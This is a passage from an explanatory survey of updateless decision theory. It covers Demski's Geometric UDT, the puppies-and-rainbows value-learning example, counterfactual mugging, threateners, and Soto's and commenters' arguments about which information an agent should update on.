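No hypothesis may do worse than it does under b. A commenter noticed that without this condition, two large losses would multiply into a large gain. The method is the Nash bargaining solution, with hypotheses in place of people. Demski also suggests giving more probable hypotheses more influence, which one can do by raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability.

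### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's motivating example is a superintelligent AI that has to learn what humans value. Its designers think it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and the AI can find out which within three seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, which are harder to make. Filling it with the thing humans don't value is worth nothing.

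A UDT agent has no trouble with this. Always making puppies is worth 45 on average, always making rainbows is worth 50, and making whichever one humans turn out to value is worth 95. It chooses the last policy and so behaves just like an agent that learns.

The problem arises from hypotheses that Demski calls nosy neighbors, under which what happens in other possible worlds matters as well as what happens in the actual one. Suppose that if humans value rainbows, they value the rainbows that the AI would have made in the puppy world just as much as those in their own, and likewise for puppies. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing otherwise, or 100 on average. Always making puppies is worth 90 on average, and matching production to what humans value is still worth 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows everywhere, even after the AI has learned that humans value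 puppies.

One could give such hypotheses zero probability, but Demski thinks human values may be like this. Someone who cares about patterns in a mathematical system, whether or not anyone runs it on a computer, cares about more than the actual world. A world can also contain detailed simulations of other worlds, or mathematical facts that describe them.

Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to match production to what humans value, which yields 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere would lose the 90 under the puppy hypothesis, so the rule excludes it. With these numbers, the AI can't do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so it stays with the fallback.

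With other numbers, the two hypotheses could gain from a trade. Suppose puppies are easier to make in the rainbow world and rainbows are easier to make in the puppy world, so that the AI could produce 180 worth of puppies in the first or 200 worth of rainbows in the second. If it makes each where it is easier to make, both hypotheses get twice as much as under the fallback. An updateful agent would miss this trade, because once it knew what humans valued, it would make only that.

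### The division into hypotheses

Under Geometric UDT, an agent doesn't pay a distant threatener whose world is a separate hypothesis. The fallback is what an updateful agent would do, which is to keep the 100. Paying would save the distant world from a terrible punishment, but it would leave the agent's own world 100 worse off than the fallback, and the rule doesn't allow that however large the punishment is. For the agent to pay, the distant world would have to provide something of value in return.

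Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. If each side of the coin is a separate hypothesis, the agent refuses to pay Omega because paying loses $100 under the heads hypothesis. If a single hypothesis contains Omega and a fair coin, the agent averages over the coin within that hypothesis and pays, for an average gain of $450. Weighting the gains by probability makes no difference, because the rule excludes any loss under any hypothesis.

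How worlds are divided into hypotheses matters just as much for a threatener the agent meets as in the distant case in the table, where the world has a weight of one in a million and the stake is one billion. Suppose that every world contains a threatener who demands 1 and can destroy 10, that 5% of these threateners are unconditional, and that the fallback is to yield. If the worlds with unconditional threateners form their own hypothesis, refusing leaves the agent 9 worse off under that hypothesis, so the agent must yield even though UDT would refuse.

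| Case | Each kind of world is a separate hypothesis | One hypothesis covers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Omega asks for $100 after heads | Refuse | Pay |
| Threatener the agent meets, 5% unconditional | Yield | Refuse |
| Distant threatener demands 100 | Refuse | Pay |

If the agent treats its whole prior as a single hypothesis, Geometric UDT is the same as UDT, since subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. If it treats every world as a separate hypothesis, it departs from the updateful policy only if doing so lowers utility in no world. The practical advice therefore depends mostly on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses, for which the proposal gives no rule.

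The choice of fallback also helps the lizards. They want an updateful policy, so Lizard World already gets its reward under b, and it would lose that reward if the lizards noticed any departure from updateful behaviour. If Lizard World is a separate hypothesis, it can block such a departure, however improbable Lizard World is and however small the reward. An agent facing the researcher with the virus would then have to pay him $100 million, unless it could compensate Lizard World in some other way. UDT, by contrast, gives in to the lizards only when their reward is large enough to make up for their world's low weight.

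### Opposed hypotheses and other objections

Demski reports that the method does badly when two hypotheses are exact opposites, such as when one assigns puppies a positive value and the other assigns them an equal negative value. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so every permitted policy leaves both with a gain of zero. The product is then always zero, and the agent becomes indifferent between the fallback and a trade that benefits every other hypothesis.

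One hypothesis with nothing to gain is enough, such as a peaceful world that no policy affects. An agent could fix this by leaving such hypotheses out of the product while ensuring that they lose nothing. But if the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can benefit one without harming another. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning methods. The agent would then have to keep the updateful policy and would pay every blackmailer who threatened more than he demanded. Demski tentatively suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, large enough to be very likely to include what humans really value.

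In the comments, one reader defended making rainbows everywhere. The reader argued that rainbows take fewer resources, and that there is no point in finding out which world one is in if the world doesn't affect the value of an outcome under either hypothesis. Demski agreed that making only rainbows would be right if the even split represented what humans actually prefer, but argued that if it represents uncertainty about their true values, Geometric UDT serves those values better, whatever they are.

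That is true only relative to the updateful policy. Compared with making rainbows everywhere, Geometric UDT gives people who value puppies 90 more and people who value rainbows 100 less. It limits how badly things can go under any one hypothesis, but its average under the agent's own prior is lower, 95 instead of 100. Demski accepts that the resulting policy is best under some "fair" prior and not under the agent's honest one. Another reader thought that the designers had given the AI the wrong goal, and should have told it to match what it observes locally instead of maximising across all worlds.

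### Updating on some things and not others

An agent could also use UDT for some kinds of information and update on the rest. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that these partly updateless theories can't all be ranked on a single scale, since one might update on coin flips but not on digits of π, and another might do the reverse.

A commenter under that post thought the natural line was between computations and observations. The agent would update on what it computes but not on what it observes. It would still pay Omega after a coin toss, but not after calculating the relevant digit of π. After that calculation, it would also stop paying a threatener who could exist only if the digit were different. The commenter's main reason was that such an agent never has a motive to avoid thinking clearly, which should keep commitment races within reasonable limits.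 A later reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly holds that an agent should rely on its prior about physics but learn about logic. The reviewer expects this to lead to something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't proved it.

This division does not help against a distant threatener whose world the agent has ruled out by observation, and it can also fail against a nearby one. If the agent works out by thought alone that a blackmailer's reasoning ends in a threat, it treats the threat as settled and pays. A blackmailer who is easy to predict could exploit this, even though the agent would refuse if it first learned of the threat from a letter.

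Soto had two objections. The first was that philosophers influenced by W. V. Quine doubt that there is a sharp line between facts of logic and facts of experience, though Soto was willing to assume that advanced agents would agree on one. The second, more serious objection was that other agents might keep the advantages of being updateless about logic and could exploit agents that gave them up. The commenter accepted the possible loss and suggested that the agent could make special commitments where it needed them. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose these commitments before it had thought much, so they might well be bad.

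Soto argues that the same problem arises if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can influence it through that information. If it doesn't, the agent has chosen in advance what to ignore, as an updateless agent already does.

Alice's game of Chicken illustrates Soto's conclusion that no rule can determine what to update on without relying on prior beliefs. Alice can judge only from her prior whether it is safe to change her action when she sees a daring predictor.

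Demski thinks an agent can still get some of both benefits, for example by accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times. Soto agrees that an agent can be updateful in some decisions and updateless in others, but says it must still give up one of the benefits in any single decision. Soto therefore thinks researchers should study which kinds of information are dangerous for agents with roughly human priors in roughly our environment. Demski would rather keep looking for general designs, starting from simplified assumptions and gradually making them more realistic.
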